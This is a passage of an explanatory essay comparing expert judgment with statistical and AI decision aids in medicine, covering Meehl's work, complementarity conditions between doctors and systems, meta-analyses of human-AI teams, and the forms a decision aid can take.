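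Premise 3 does not account for the possibility that a person and software together do better than either alone, or for reasons unrelated to error rates, such as people's ability to contest a decision. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises an argument by Wang and colleagues that using predictions to make consequential decisions about people is presumptively illegitimate, partly because those people have limited means to contest the result. Someone who accepts this could want a human decision even if the algorithm made fewer errors. But having a person decide in name only might not help. The paper also cites work by Green showing that requirements for human oversight have repeatedly lent legitimacy to algorithms whose underlying problems remained unfixed. If a model has the wrong target, a person who trusts its score will make the same error.

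### Meehl and the broken leg

Psychologists and sociologists have been testing premise 2 for about a century. In the 1920s, the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as age, type of offence and whether they had held a job. He scored each fact 0 or 1 and added them up. According to Recht, Burgess compared this tally with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men who had appeared before the parole board. When the psychiatrists predicted that a man would keep to his parole, they were right 85% and 80% of the time, and the tally was right 86% of the time. When they predicted a violation, they were right 30% and 51% of the time, against 51% for the tally. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", whereas the tally gave a prediction for everyone.

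The psychologist Paul Meehl discussed this study and a dozen others in a 1954 book comparing clinical prediction, in which an expert weighs the evidence informally, with statistical prediction, which uses a formula. He found that the formulas were seldom worse than the experts and often much better. His claim applied to questions with a short list of possible outcomes, when the expert and the formula had the same data and were judged on average performance. He considered clinical expertise indispensable for open-ended questions.

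Later reviews supported his conclusion. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. In Recht's breakdown of its 136 comparisons, the formulas won by at least five percentage points in 46%, the two methods were within about five points of each other in 48%, and the clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. A 2006 review of 48 comparisons favoured statistical methods in 52% and clinicians in 10%.

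These results are strong evidence against premise 2 as a general claim, but they do not show that formulas are accurate. *Promises and pitfalls* cites an investigation of a tool that predicted reoffending correctly only about 65% of the time. A follow-up study found that people with no background in criminal justice did just as well.

Recht argues that the formulas' success follows almost by definition from how researchers score the contest. Put everyone with the same record into one group, and let *q* be the share of the group who have the outcome. Let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the score for predicting *p* when the outcome is *y*, which is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Everyone in the group must receive the same prediction, so the group's average score is:

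*q* × *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) × *S*(*p*, 0)

The best prediction therefore depends only on the scoring rule and on *q*, which a statistician can estimate by counting past cases. The Brier score is the squared difference between prediction and outcome, so lower is better, and the best prediction under it is *q*. Predicting 10% for each of the 100 patients scores 0.09. The doctor with real private information can predict 40% for the 20 unsteady patients and 2.5% for the rest, which scores 0.0675. The doctor with the groundless feeling, using the same two numbers, scores 0.1125 on average. A person who has only the record can at best match the counted rate, and will score worse by guessing at differences between identical records. Nobody knows *q* for future patients, so the formula's advantage depends on the future being like the past.

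Meehl accepted that experts sometimes notice facts that the formula lacks. In his example, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table. But Meehl argued that we can check how often experts are right when they claim that a case is different. If they do worse than the table even in those cases, we should ignore their claims.

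In the patient example, the costs determine the thresholds for such a check. Admitting a patient when the software recommends observation is justified if more than 25.9% of the patients for whom doctors make this exception turn out to be ill. Sending a patient home instead is justified if the share is below 3.6%. The unsteady patients, at 40%, meet the first standard, and the others, at 2.5%, meet the second. With the groundless feeling, both shares are 10%, so neither exception is justified. A broken leg is an unusually clear exception because everyone knows how it affects a trip to the cinema, whereas a hospital would have to measure the link between an unsteady walk and a particular illness.

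### Testing whether experts know more than the record

Meehl's check requires experts to say when they are making an exception. Alur and colleagues (2023) developed a test that needs only past records, decisions and outcomes. It pairs patients whose records are identical or nearly identical, then swaps the doctor's decisions within each pair with a probability of one half. It repeats this many times to measure how well the swapped decisions usually match the outcomes. Swapping should make little difference if the doctor used only the record, so if the real decisions match much better, the doctor probably had information that wasn't in it.

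A doctor can pass this test and still be less accurate than the software, like the doctor with 86% accuracy in the example. The test does not identify what the doctor knew, and it becomes less reliable when the paired records are not identical. Passing it also does not guarantee that a hospital can combine the doctor's knowledge with the software's output.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2024) extended this work using data on 3,617 patients who came to three hospitals with acute bleeding in the digestive tract. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. The Glasgow-Blatchford Score, which runs from 0 to 23, estimates the risk from nine facts, including pulse, blood pressure and haemoglobin. The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient then needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died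 within 30 days, and a discharge as correct if the patient neither died nor returned to hospital within that time.

| Rule | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | High-risk patients admitted | Low-risk patients sent home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score is above 0 | 88% | 53% | 99% | 19% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
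| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

A cut-off of 7 produces the most correct decisions, but it sends home 27% of the "high-risk" patients, meaning those who had one of the bad outcomes. At the cut-off where the score matches the doctors by identifying 99% of high-risk patients, it does slightly worse than they do, because it sends home 19% of low-risk patients and they send home 24%. Much of the score's apparent superiority therefore comes from accepting more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms, which requires a judgement about how much harm each kind of error does.

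The doctors did seem to know things the score does not include. Alur and colleagues used 2,893 of the patients to build seven groups within which simple decision trees could no longer usefully separate high-risk from low-risk patients. In some of these groups, the doctors' decisions were still related to the outcomes among the other 724 patients. But adding the doctors' decisions to the predictions reduced the average squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which could be due to chance.

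Their framework also gives a minimum for how much such information can improve predictions. Within a group that the available models cannot divide any further, adding the expert's judgement reduces the squared error by at least four times the square of its covariance with the outcome, apart from a small approximation error. In the example of the 100 patients, 8% are both unsteady and ill, compared with the 2% expected if the two were unrelated. The covariance is the difference, 0.06, so the guaranteed reduction is 0.0144. The actual reduction is 0.0225, from 0.09 to 0.0675.

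Doctors' knowledge may help with some groups of patients and not others, so a hospital could consult doctors selectively. Alur and colleagues tried a rule that left one group to the doctors and automated 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of high-risk patients and 53.6% of low-risk ones, whereas the doctors admitted 77.0% of low-risk patients. They caution that the rule may be unsuitable for real use because, under guidelines, an algorithm should catch at least 99% of high-risk patients.

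### Decision2Care

The Glasgow-Blatchford Score is a simple formula from 2000. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much newer system, Decision2Care, which can work through a whole emergency case by choosing from fixed lists. At each step, a model assigns a probability to every option, such as examining the patient, ordering a scan or giving a final diagnosis. A separate program carries out the most probable action and adds the result to the record, and the model then reassesses the options. In one case, the model put the probability of gallbladder inflammation at 89% based on the patient's history, although surgeons had already removed the gallbladder. A chest scan later raised the probability of the correct diagnosis, a blood clot in the lung, from 45% to 96%.

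Bao and colleagues tested the system on the records of 546 emergency admissions with 12 diseases. It diagnosed 86.5% correctly, averaged over five runs. Agents built on three large language models, which write out their reasoning as text, scored between 86.1% and 91.7%. Decision2Care took a median of 2.2 seconds per case, while the agents took more than 90. Its average conceals large differences between diseases, and these five were its worst:

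| Recorded diagnosis | Admissions | Decision2Care | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding around the brain | 7 | 42.9% | 22.9–40.0% |
| Pneumonia | 21 | 45.7% | 37.1–53.3% |
| Heart failure | 13 | 64.6% | 78.5–81.5% |
| Heart attack | 13 | 69.2% | 83.1–86.2% |
| Gallbladder inflammation | 129 | 77.7% | 81.2–91.0% |

Four of these rows contain too few patients for precise estimates. Still, an accuracy figure counts all errors equally, even though missing a bleed around the brain is far more dangerous than the system's most common error with gallbladder inflammation, which was to record gallstones but not the inflammation.

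Physicians also made errors. In an earlier study, four of them correctly diagnosed 77.6% of 290 admissions. Decision2Care scored 84.6% when its results were weighted to the same mix of diseases. Bao and colleagues could not match the two sets of results case by case because nobody has published which admissions the physicians saw. The physicians also had to take each history from a simulated patient instructed to limit what it revealed, whereas Decision2Care received the recorded history. They never met the real patients, so they could not notice, for example, that someone could barely stand. The comparison is therefore evidence about who makes better use of recorded information, which is what Meehl studied, and it excludes the private information a doctor has at the bedside.

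Decision2Care can also indicate which of its diagnoses are doubtful. In one run, Bao and colleagues picked out the 269 admissions (49.3% of the total) in which it was most confident, and it was right in 265 (98.5%). Nearly half of these were appendicitis, which it almost always diagnosed correctly. In the other 277 admissions, it was right about 76% of the time. A hospital might ask physicians to review these 277, but the study does not report how well physicians would diagnose those patients. If physicians find the same cases hard, review may not correct many of the errors.

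The system was highly confident in four of its wrong diagnoses, and Bao and colleagues traced each one to a single imaging report. In one case, an ultrasound report described findings "compatible with acute cholecystitis" (gallbladder inflammation), and the system adopted that diagnosis although the recorded one was pancreatitis. Another error may lie partly in the recorded diagnosis, which was treated as the correct answer. A scan from the day after an operation showed internal bleeding, which the system gave as the diagnosis, while the hospital had recorded the gallbladder inflammation that led to the operation.

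The evaluation was retrospective, and all the diagnostic cases came from one medical centre. It does not show how physicians would use the system or whether patients would benefit. Decision2Care gets more than one diagnosis in eight wrong and still has the higher average, but neither fact settles whether the software or the physician should decide. A useful trial would have physicians diagnose patients like the 277 doubtful admissions in person, with and without the software, and would weigh each error by the harm it would cause.

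## When a person with an aid does better than either alone

Suppose such a trial found that physicians made fewer harmful errors with Decision2Care than without it. The hospital would then know that the software helps its physicians. To learn whether physicians using the software also do better than the software alone, the hospital would have to let the software diagnose the same patients by itself.

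Complementarity is the result in which a person with an aid performs better than the person alone and the system alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write it as a condition on each one's loss over the same set of cases:

L(team) < min{L(person), L(system)}

Improving on the unaided person is easier, because the team's loss only has to be lower than the person's. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, illustrate the difference with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, in which participants received advice from a system that was right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the system. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with it. The system helped both groups,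 but only the bird classifiers achieved complementarity, because on the hotel reviews the system alone did better than the people using it.

Many evaluations don't test the system alone. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies of clinicians working with and without AI. With AI, clinicians found 79% of cancers, compared with 66% without it, and correctly cleared 87% of patients without cancer, compared with 82%, although the review describes the overall improvement as not statistically significant. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, comparing people with and without an aid is useful when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation, since the unaided person is then the only alternative. If full automation is an option, this comparison can't show whether the clinician should stay involved.

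### Eight patterns of right and wrong

In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) worked out what a team needs for complementarity when a question has two possible answers, such as whether a lesion is present. The person first answers alone, then sees the system's answer, then gives a final answer. Each of the three answers can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. The table shows how often each occurred when radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans and when endoscopists diagnosed colorectal lesions from video clips.

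| Person at first | System | Final decision | What the person did | Knee MRI | Colorectal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Kept a shared error | 82 | 1,126 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Abandoned a shared error | 1 | 245 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Rejected right advice | 238 | 251 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Accepted right advice | 46 | 827 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Accepted wrong advice | 21 | 540 |
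| Right | Wrong | Right | Rejected wrong advice | 202 | 954 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Abandoned a shared right answer | 11 | 173 |
| Right | Right | Right | Kept a shared right answer | 947 | 6,464 |

Assume for now that whenever the person and the system agree, the final decision is the answer they share. The team's result can then differ from the system's only when the person rejects its advice. Rejecting wrong advice gains a right answer that the system missed, and rejecting right advice loses one that it had. Therefore:

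team's right answers − system's right answers = wrong advice rejected − right advice rejected

In the same way, the team's result can differ from the person's first answers only when the person accepts advice that conflicts with them:

team's right answers − person's right answers = right advice accepted − wrong advice accepted

Complementarity requires the person to correct the system more often than they spoil its right answers, and the system to correct the person more often than it misleads them. Campagner and colleagues call these conditions Human Correction and Algorithmic Correction, and prove that together they are necessary and sufficient as long as the final decision is the shared answer whenever the person and system agree. If the system alone is more accurate than the person alone, only Human Correction needs checking, because a team that beats the system also beats the person.

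The table shows that people sometimes abandon an answer the system has just confirmed. Accounting for this means adding the number of shared errors abandoned to both differences and subtracting the number of shared right answers abandoned. The team achieves complementarity if both totals are positive.

In the knee study, the radiologists rejected wrong advice 202 times and right advice 238 times, a net loss of 36 right answers. They lost another 10 by changing 11 right answers and only one wrong answer on which they and the system had agreed. Radiologists using the system therefore gave 46 fewer right answers in 1,548 readings than the system alone, with an accuracy of 77% against 80%. They gave 15 more than radiologists working alone, who reached 76%. The system slightly improved the radiologists' accuracy, but a hospital that cared only about accuracy would have done better to use the system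 alone.

The endoscopists rejected wrong advice 954 times and right advice 251 times. They accepted right advice 827 times and wrong advice 540 times, and gained another 72 right answers in cases where they had agreed with the system but then changed their answer. With the system's advice, they were right 80% of the time, compared with 77% on their own and 73% for the system alone.

The knee team failed even though its members differed in ways that could have helped it. In 95% of the readings, at least one of the two answers, the radiologist's first answer or the system's, was right. A radiologist who always knew which answer to believe when the two conflicted would have been right in 95% of the readings.

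### Seven clinical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven sets of clinical data. The two right-hand columns show how many final decisions were right and how many were wrong when the doctor and the system disagreed.

| Study | Doctor | System | Team | Doctor rejected the advice: right / wrong | Doctor accepted the advice: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
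| Heart traces (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

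Three of the seven teams achieved complementarity, on spinal X-rays, ulcerative colitis and colorectal lesions. In these three, the doctors on their own were more accurate than the system, though only by a point on the X-rays, while in the other four the system was more accurate. Accepting the system's advice did more good than harm in every study, so all four failures came from doctors rejecting it.

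Doctors in the four failed studies mostly trusted the system too little, judging by Campagner and colleagues' counts. When the system was right and the doctors were wrong, they rejected its advice in 59% to 84% of cases. Doctors whose first answer was right kept it in about 85% to 91% of the cases in which the system was wrong. These counts fit this explanation better than the "dominance trap" that Campagner and colleagues propose, in which a strong system makes people rely on it too much and stop correcting it. A strong system does create a difficulty, because it makes few errors for a doctor to correct and gives a lot of right advice for a doctor to reject.

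The ulcerative colitis result may also overstate how much the system helped. Doctors using the system gave 70 more right answers than they had alone, but in 37 of those cases the system had given the same wrong answer as the doctor. The doctors may have corrected these simply by looking again. A group that answered twice without advice would have tested this.

The X-ray team had the largest gain, nine percentage points, but its result rests on 288 decisions about 12 images. Five of the seven studies used simulated systems. The studies also didn't cover a random sample of clinical tools, so the rate of three in seven can't be used to estimate how often complementarity occurs in hospitals.

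### Knowing when to ignore an aid

These conditions describe a team's record, but a doctor can't use them to decide which advice to reject. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989) examined this problem for expert systems of the 1980s in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* They imagined an aid that is right 70% of the time and a user who is right 60% of the time alone. The user considers each piece of advice but can't tell good from bad, and accepts half of it. Considering the advice leaves less time to solve the problem, so after a rejection the user is right only 40% of the time. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 40% = 55%, which is lower than the accuracy of either alone.

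If the user can partly tell good advice from bad, and accepts 70% of the right advice and 30% of the wrong advice, accuracy rises to 66%. This is better than the user alone, but routinely accepting the aid's advice would still be better. Lehner and colleagues calculate a higher team accuracy, 74%, for users who can correctly predict 70% of the time whether they will solve a problem, consult the aid only when they expect to fail, and lose no time in making that prediction. This calculation assumes that the aid is equally likely to be right whether or not the user would have been.

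The assumption matters because a user who solves only problems that the aid also solves cannot correct the aid's errors. For this reason, Lehner and colleagues questioned the popular idea of designing aids to imitate human experts.

### Why following the more confident one is not safe

When a doctor and a system disagree, following whichever is more confident can do worse than either alone, even if both give perfectly calibrated probabilities. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. The following 16 invented patients show how it can happen.

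| Patients | Condition | Doctor's probability of illness | Software's probability of illness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Healthy | 25% | 80% |
| 1 | Ill | 25% | 100% |
| 12 | Ill | 100% | 80% |

The doctor and the software are both calibrated. The doctor gives four patients a 25% probability of being ill, and one of them is. The software gives 15 patients an 80% probability, and 12 of them are ill. If a probability above 50% counts as a diagnosis of illness, the doctor is right about 15 patients and the software about 13. For the three healthy patients, the rule uses the software's probability, because 80% is further from 50% than 25% is. It therefore misdiagnoses all three and, like the software, is right about 13 patients.

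Suppose 16 more patients follow the same pattern, but with the doctor's and the software's probabilities swapped. Across all 32 patients, the doctor and the software are each right 28 times, while the rule is right only 26 times.

Peng and colleagues consider any fixed rule that receives only the calibrated probabilities and returns yes or no. They prove that if such a rule is never less accurate than the least accurate participant, whatever the cases, it must essentially always follow the same participant. The proof works like the example. Wherever a rule contradicts the doctor, one can construct a group of patients on whom it does worse than the doctor and no better than the software. One can do the same for the software, and mixing the two groups produces a population on which the rule is less accurate than both.

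The theorem's one exception is that it is safe to follow a calibrated participant who is completely certain. A hospital could therefore let software decide and have doctors override it only for obvious errors, as with Meehl's broken leg. Being 95% confident is not enough, because calibration describes all the cases that receive a given probability, and that probability may be far off for the cases where the other participant disagrees. In the example, a quarter of the patients to whom the doctor gives a 25% chance of illness are ill, but none of the patients in that group to whom the software gives 80% are ill.

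Complementarity is still possible under the theorem, but nobody can guarantee it from confidence alone, without knowing how the two sets of predictions relate to each other and to the outcomes. A hospital can learn how they relate by recording what the doctor predicted, what the software predicted and what happened. A doctor can also go back and examine the patient, which a rule that uses only two numbers can't do.

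The proof covers questions with two answers, under scoring that counts every error equally. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens with more answers or most other ways of scoring, so the theorem does not directly apply to a choice between sending a patient home, observing them and admitting them, where some errors are worse than others.

### When the errors overlap

Joint records are often missing when software is new or people use it for a new task. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask how a person can safely use a system in that situation. In their main model, the person and the system each estimate an unknown number with normally distributed errors, and the aim is to minimise the squared error. The person knows how good their own estimates are and how these relate to the system's, but not how closely the system's estimates follow the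 truth.

Byun and Wilder look for a way of using the system that never does worse than ignoring it, for any system quality the person considers possible, and does better in at least one case. Despite the paper's title, this standard compares the team only with the unaided person, so meeting it is not enough for complementarity as defined here.

If the person knew the system's exact quality, any new information in its output could help. If they don't, two conditions are sufficient. The system's estimates must have at least some minimum positive relation to the truth, and its errors must not be positively correlated with the person's, meaning that the two must not tend to err in the same direction. If their errors are positively correlated, a safe improvement exists only when:

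γ < δ × (error variance of the person's estimates ÷ total variance of the person's estimates)

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest possible covariance between the system's estimates and the truth. If δ is 0.4 and error makes up half of the variance in the person's estimates, γ must be below 0.2. If the person is an expert and error makes up only 10% of that variance, γ must be below 0.04, so a more accurate person can tolerate less shared error.

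Byun and Wilder then measured how closely errors in people's forecasts correlated with errors in forecasts by the language models GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. The correlation was 0.96 on ForecastBench, a collection of questions about future events, and 0.22 on predictions of the results of 43 social science experiments. Byun and Wilder also tried prompts that told the models to disagree, to correct likely human errors or to use different information. Only one of the 12 combinations of prompt and task made the correlation negative, and it reduced the squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. These results concern forecasting, and correlations may differ in medicine or child welfare.

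The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. It reports that groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than either medical professionals or AI systems alone, because the two made systematically different errors that cancelled out. A group can benefit from these differences by voting or averaging, without anyone deciding whose advice to trust. But if a hospital acts directly on the combined diagnosis, no person makes the choice, so the arrangement is full automation with human input.

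### What hundreds of experiments found

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for complementarity in 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They put different tasks on one scale using Hedges' *g*, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary.

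On average, the teams performed better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the person and the AI (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). So the typical result was improvement without complementarity. The results varied widely around these averages:

| Comparisons | Team against the better of the two (*g*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
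| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Person stronger than AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger than person | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The negative result for choices among fixed options is the one relevant to judges, doctors and caseworkers. About 85% of the comparisons involved such choices, and in most of them the person and the AI each made the complete decision before the person made the final one. The figure for creative work comes from only 34 comparisons and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant.

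The seven clinical studies show the same split by who was stronger. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Doctors' habit of keeping their own answers may also contribute. In five of the seven studies, they did so in more than two-thirds of disagreements. This habit causes many errors when the system is usually right, but few when the doctor is usually right, and then even a few well-chosen changes of mind produce complementarity.

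The experiments may not represent real workplaces. Many used students or paid online workers, and researchers chose the tasks. The method also sets a slightly harsh standard when the person and the AI are about equally good, because chance then helps decide which counts as better.

A newer analysis finds the same pattern for generative AI, which produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search for experiments, read them and extract the results, which produced 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers by October 2026. Teams did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (*g* = −0.35). Only 171 comparisons included the AI alone, so there is much less evidence on complementarity than the total suggests. The researchers checked just 30 papers themselves at each stage, and a second AI agent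 from a different model family audited others. Peer-reviewed experiments take time to publish, so many of the models tested are no longer the best available.

Both analyses suggest that dividing up the work may be better than having the person and the aid work on the same decision. The 2024 analysis included only three experiments that assigned separate subtasks in advance, too few for a firm result. In the 2026 data, teams with some division of labour performed better on both measures, but the experiments also differed in other ways, so this does not prove that the division caused the improvement.

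### Whether people had a chance to learn

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* that the 2024 average is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no way to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined all 74 papers behind that average. The typical study was one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers included such feedback.

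Teams with feedback scored slightly above the better of their two members (*g* = 0.12) and teams without it slightly below (*g* = −0.17), but neither result was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its advice. The estimate was 0.30 with explanations and feedback, though its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. It was −0.31 with explanations alone, with an interval entirely below zero. An explanation may make advice more persuasive without helping people check it, whereas feedback shows them when the explanations accompany correct answers.

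This fits the no-free-lunch theorem, since feedback is how a person learns whether they or the aid tends to be right when the two disagree. But none of the experiments randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues can't show that feedback caused the better results. Feedback is also harder to provide outside the laboratory, partly because of the selective labels problem. Even when an option is chosen, its outcome may stay unknown, as when a doctor never hears what happened to a patient who went home.

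Berger and colleagues also cite a more basic objection by Hullman and colleagues, which is that in some experiments even a perfectly rational participant could not have worked out the right answer from the information provided. Poor results in such an experiment are weak evidence that people are bad at using advice.

### Accuracy is sometimes the wrong measure

Many of these experiments measure only overall accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that even when AI is more accurate on average, it may be worth including a person who prevents rare but very serious errors.

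In the earlier example of 100 patients with identical records, a doctor using the software can do better than either alone. Ten of the patients are ill, and eight of those are among the 20 who can barely stand. Suppose the doctor knows from experience that two in five such unsteady patients are ill, but has no good estimate for the others. Working alone, the doctor admits the 20 and keeps the other 80 under observation as a precaution, at an average cost of 3.94 per patient. The software uses only the records and chooses observation for everyone, at an average cost of 4.7. Given the software's estimate that about 10 of the 100 are ill, the doctor can work out that only about two of them are among the 80. That is a risk of 2.5%, low enough to send those 80 home, which lowers the average cost to 3.2.

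The same team of doctor and software is still less accurate than the software alone (86% against 90%). An evaluation based on accuracy would therefore favour automation, even though the software's decisions cost almost 50% more than the team's.

*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes measuring what information each side has that the other has not used. In the example, the doctor knows who is unsteady and the software has the overall rate. Such a measure can reveal a missed opportunity even when the team performs poorly, as the knee radiologists did.

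Ferrario and colleagues raise further objections to relying on complementarity. It is a relative standard, so a bad doctor and a bad system meet it if together they are slightly less bad than either is alone. No team can beat a system that makes no errors, though following such a system would be reasonable. An average gain can hide worse results for one group of patients. Complementarity can also be measured only once the outcomes are known, so it can't help a doctor decide whether to trust the system's advice or their own judgment about a current patient. Ferrario and colleagues conclude that a record of complementarity is useful evidence that a team is reliable, but neither necessary nor sufficient.

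*Addressing the Synergy Gap* (Turchi, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) also proposes assessing whether people keep real control, whether the system fits their existing work, and whether someone can later trace who contributed what to a decision. Meeting these criteria can justify using an aid that adds no accuracy, but it doesn't make up for harmful decisions.

Finally, a gain has to be worth the effort it takes. In the ulcerative colitis study, doctors gave 70 more correct answers in 4,336 readings, about one extra for every 62 readings, but had to judge each case twice. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong reading does and what else the doctors could have done with the time.

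## The forms an aid can take

The doctors in the ulcerative colitis study had to judge each case twice because the system answered the same question they did. An aid can also do less, such as finding a test result, or more, such as ruling out options. The table orders seven forms by how much each settles before the doctor chooses, and shows what each might produce in the hospital example.

| Form | What the doctor receives | What the doctor still does |
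|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | This morning's blood test and last year's scan | Interprets them and chooses |
| Checking rules | A warning that a planned drug conflicts with an allergy | Decides whether the warning applies, and chooses |
| Risk score | "10% risk of illness" | Weighs the harms and chooses |
| Evidence for and against | Findings that support or count against each option | Weighs the findings and chooses |
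| Recommendation | "Observe" | Accepts or overrides |
| Shortlist | "Observe or admit" | Chooses from the list |
| Deferral | Only the patients the system does not decide on | Decides what to do with those patients |

A recommendation restricts the doctor less than a mandatory shortlist does, because the doctor can still choose any option. The same model can support several forms of aid. A hospital could display the probabilities that Decision2Care gives to each option, recommend the top one, list the top few, or pass doubtful cases to a physician.

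### Supplying the right data

Richard, Mayag and colleagues argue in *What does it mean to provide decision support* (2020) that doctors in routine consultations need help finding data more than they need advice. They call this kind of support "adjustive" because it adjusts to how the decision-maker already works.

One example comes from the public hospitals of Lyon, France, where researchers modelled a consultation by observing endocrinologists (hormone specialists) and analysing more than 12,000 logged computer events. In the model, the doctor first asks whether the known data are enough to prescribe something. If not, the doctor decides which missing item to look for, finds it and asks again. If they are enough, the doctor prescribes, checks whether the patient needs anything else, and ends the consultation when nothing remains. Judging by the model, doctors seem to spend more time searching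 for data than analysing them. The proposed system would learn from past searches which data doctors tend to need for a given kind of patient, and display them at the start.

Richard and colleagues expect this to save time without eroding doctors' diagnostic skills or taking over their responsibility. That is plausible, but their evidence is observations and logs from one specialty, not a trial of the tool. Choosing what to display can also influence the decision. If doctors seldom open the kidney results of patients with certain symptoms, a system that learns from their searches will leave those results out, and a doctor who sees a tidy summary has less reason to look for them. If a language model writes the summary, it may also misstate the record, whereas a list of the original documents would not.

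### Checking rules and guidelines

A rule checker compares a patient's record, and sometimes the doctor's planned action, with written if-then rules, then issues an alert, a reminder or a list of steps. Richard and colleagues describe one system that alerts doctors when a patient meets the criteria for severe aortic disease, and another that warns of past allergies before a contrast dye injection for a scan. The doctor decides whether the rule fits the patient. Anyone who doubts an alert can read the rule behind it, which is rarely possible with a statistical model.

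Rule checkers seem to help most where staff lack training or guidelines are new to them. In Richard and colleagues' review, health centres in Ghana had fewer complications and deaths after a year with such a system, although a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. In routine consultations, doctors often know the guideline already, so the software mainly adds typing. Studies from 1997 to 2003 found that doctors overrode between 54% and 91% of computer recommendations. Those rates don't show whether the doctors were right, but a doctor who dismisses most alerts may also dismiss one that matters. Rules can also go out of date, and guidelines for two diseases can conflict when a patient has both.

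### Giving a risk score

A risk score reduces the record to the probability of one outcome. The doctor still has to add whatever the record leaves out, decide how bad each error would be, and choose. Hullman and colleagues show that no summary of the record is more useful than the correct probability to a decision-maker who knows only the record, because that probability is enough to find the option with the lowest expected loss.

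Real scores often fall short of this because they leave out something the doctor needs. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of two patients, one getting worse and the other recovering, whose measurements may be identical at some moment. A model that receives only those measurements gives both the same score, although one is ready to go home and the other will soon need critical care. A model that also received the earlier measurements could tell them apart.

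Sokol and colleagues' main example is sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body injures itself while responding to an infection. The current definition for children requires a suspected infection, which in practice means a doctor has ordered a microbiological test. A model trained on this definition therefore partly predicts when doctors order tests. Developers also commonly assume that a laboratory result is available as soon as staff take the sample. They then evaluate the model using results that nobody at the bedside would have had yet, so its accuracy will drop in real use.

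### Setting out evidence for and against

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI". A doctor names a diagnosis or option to consider, and the system sets out the evidence for and against it without making a recommendation. The doctor can do the same for other options before choosing.

One way to measure the strength of a finding is to compare how common it is in ill and healthy patients. If 60% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones have a raised blood marker, finding it triples the odds of illness. A patient who had a 5% chance of illness before the test, or odds of 1 to 19, now has odds of 3 to 19, or about 14%.

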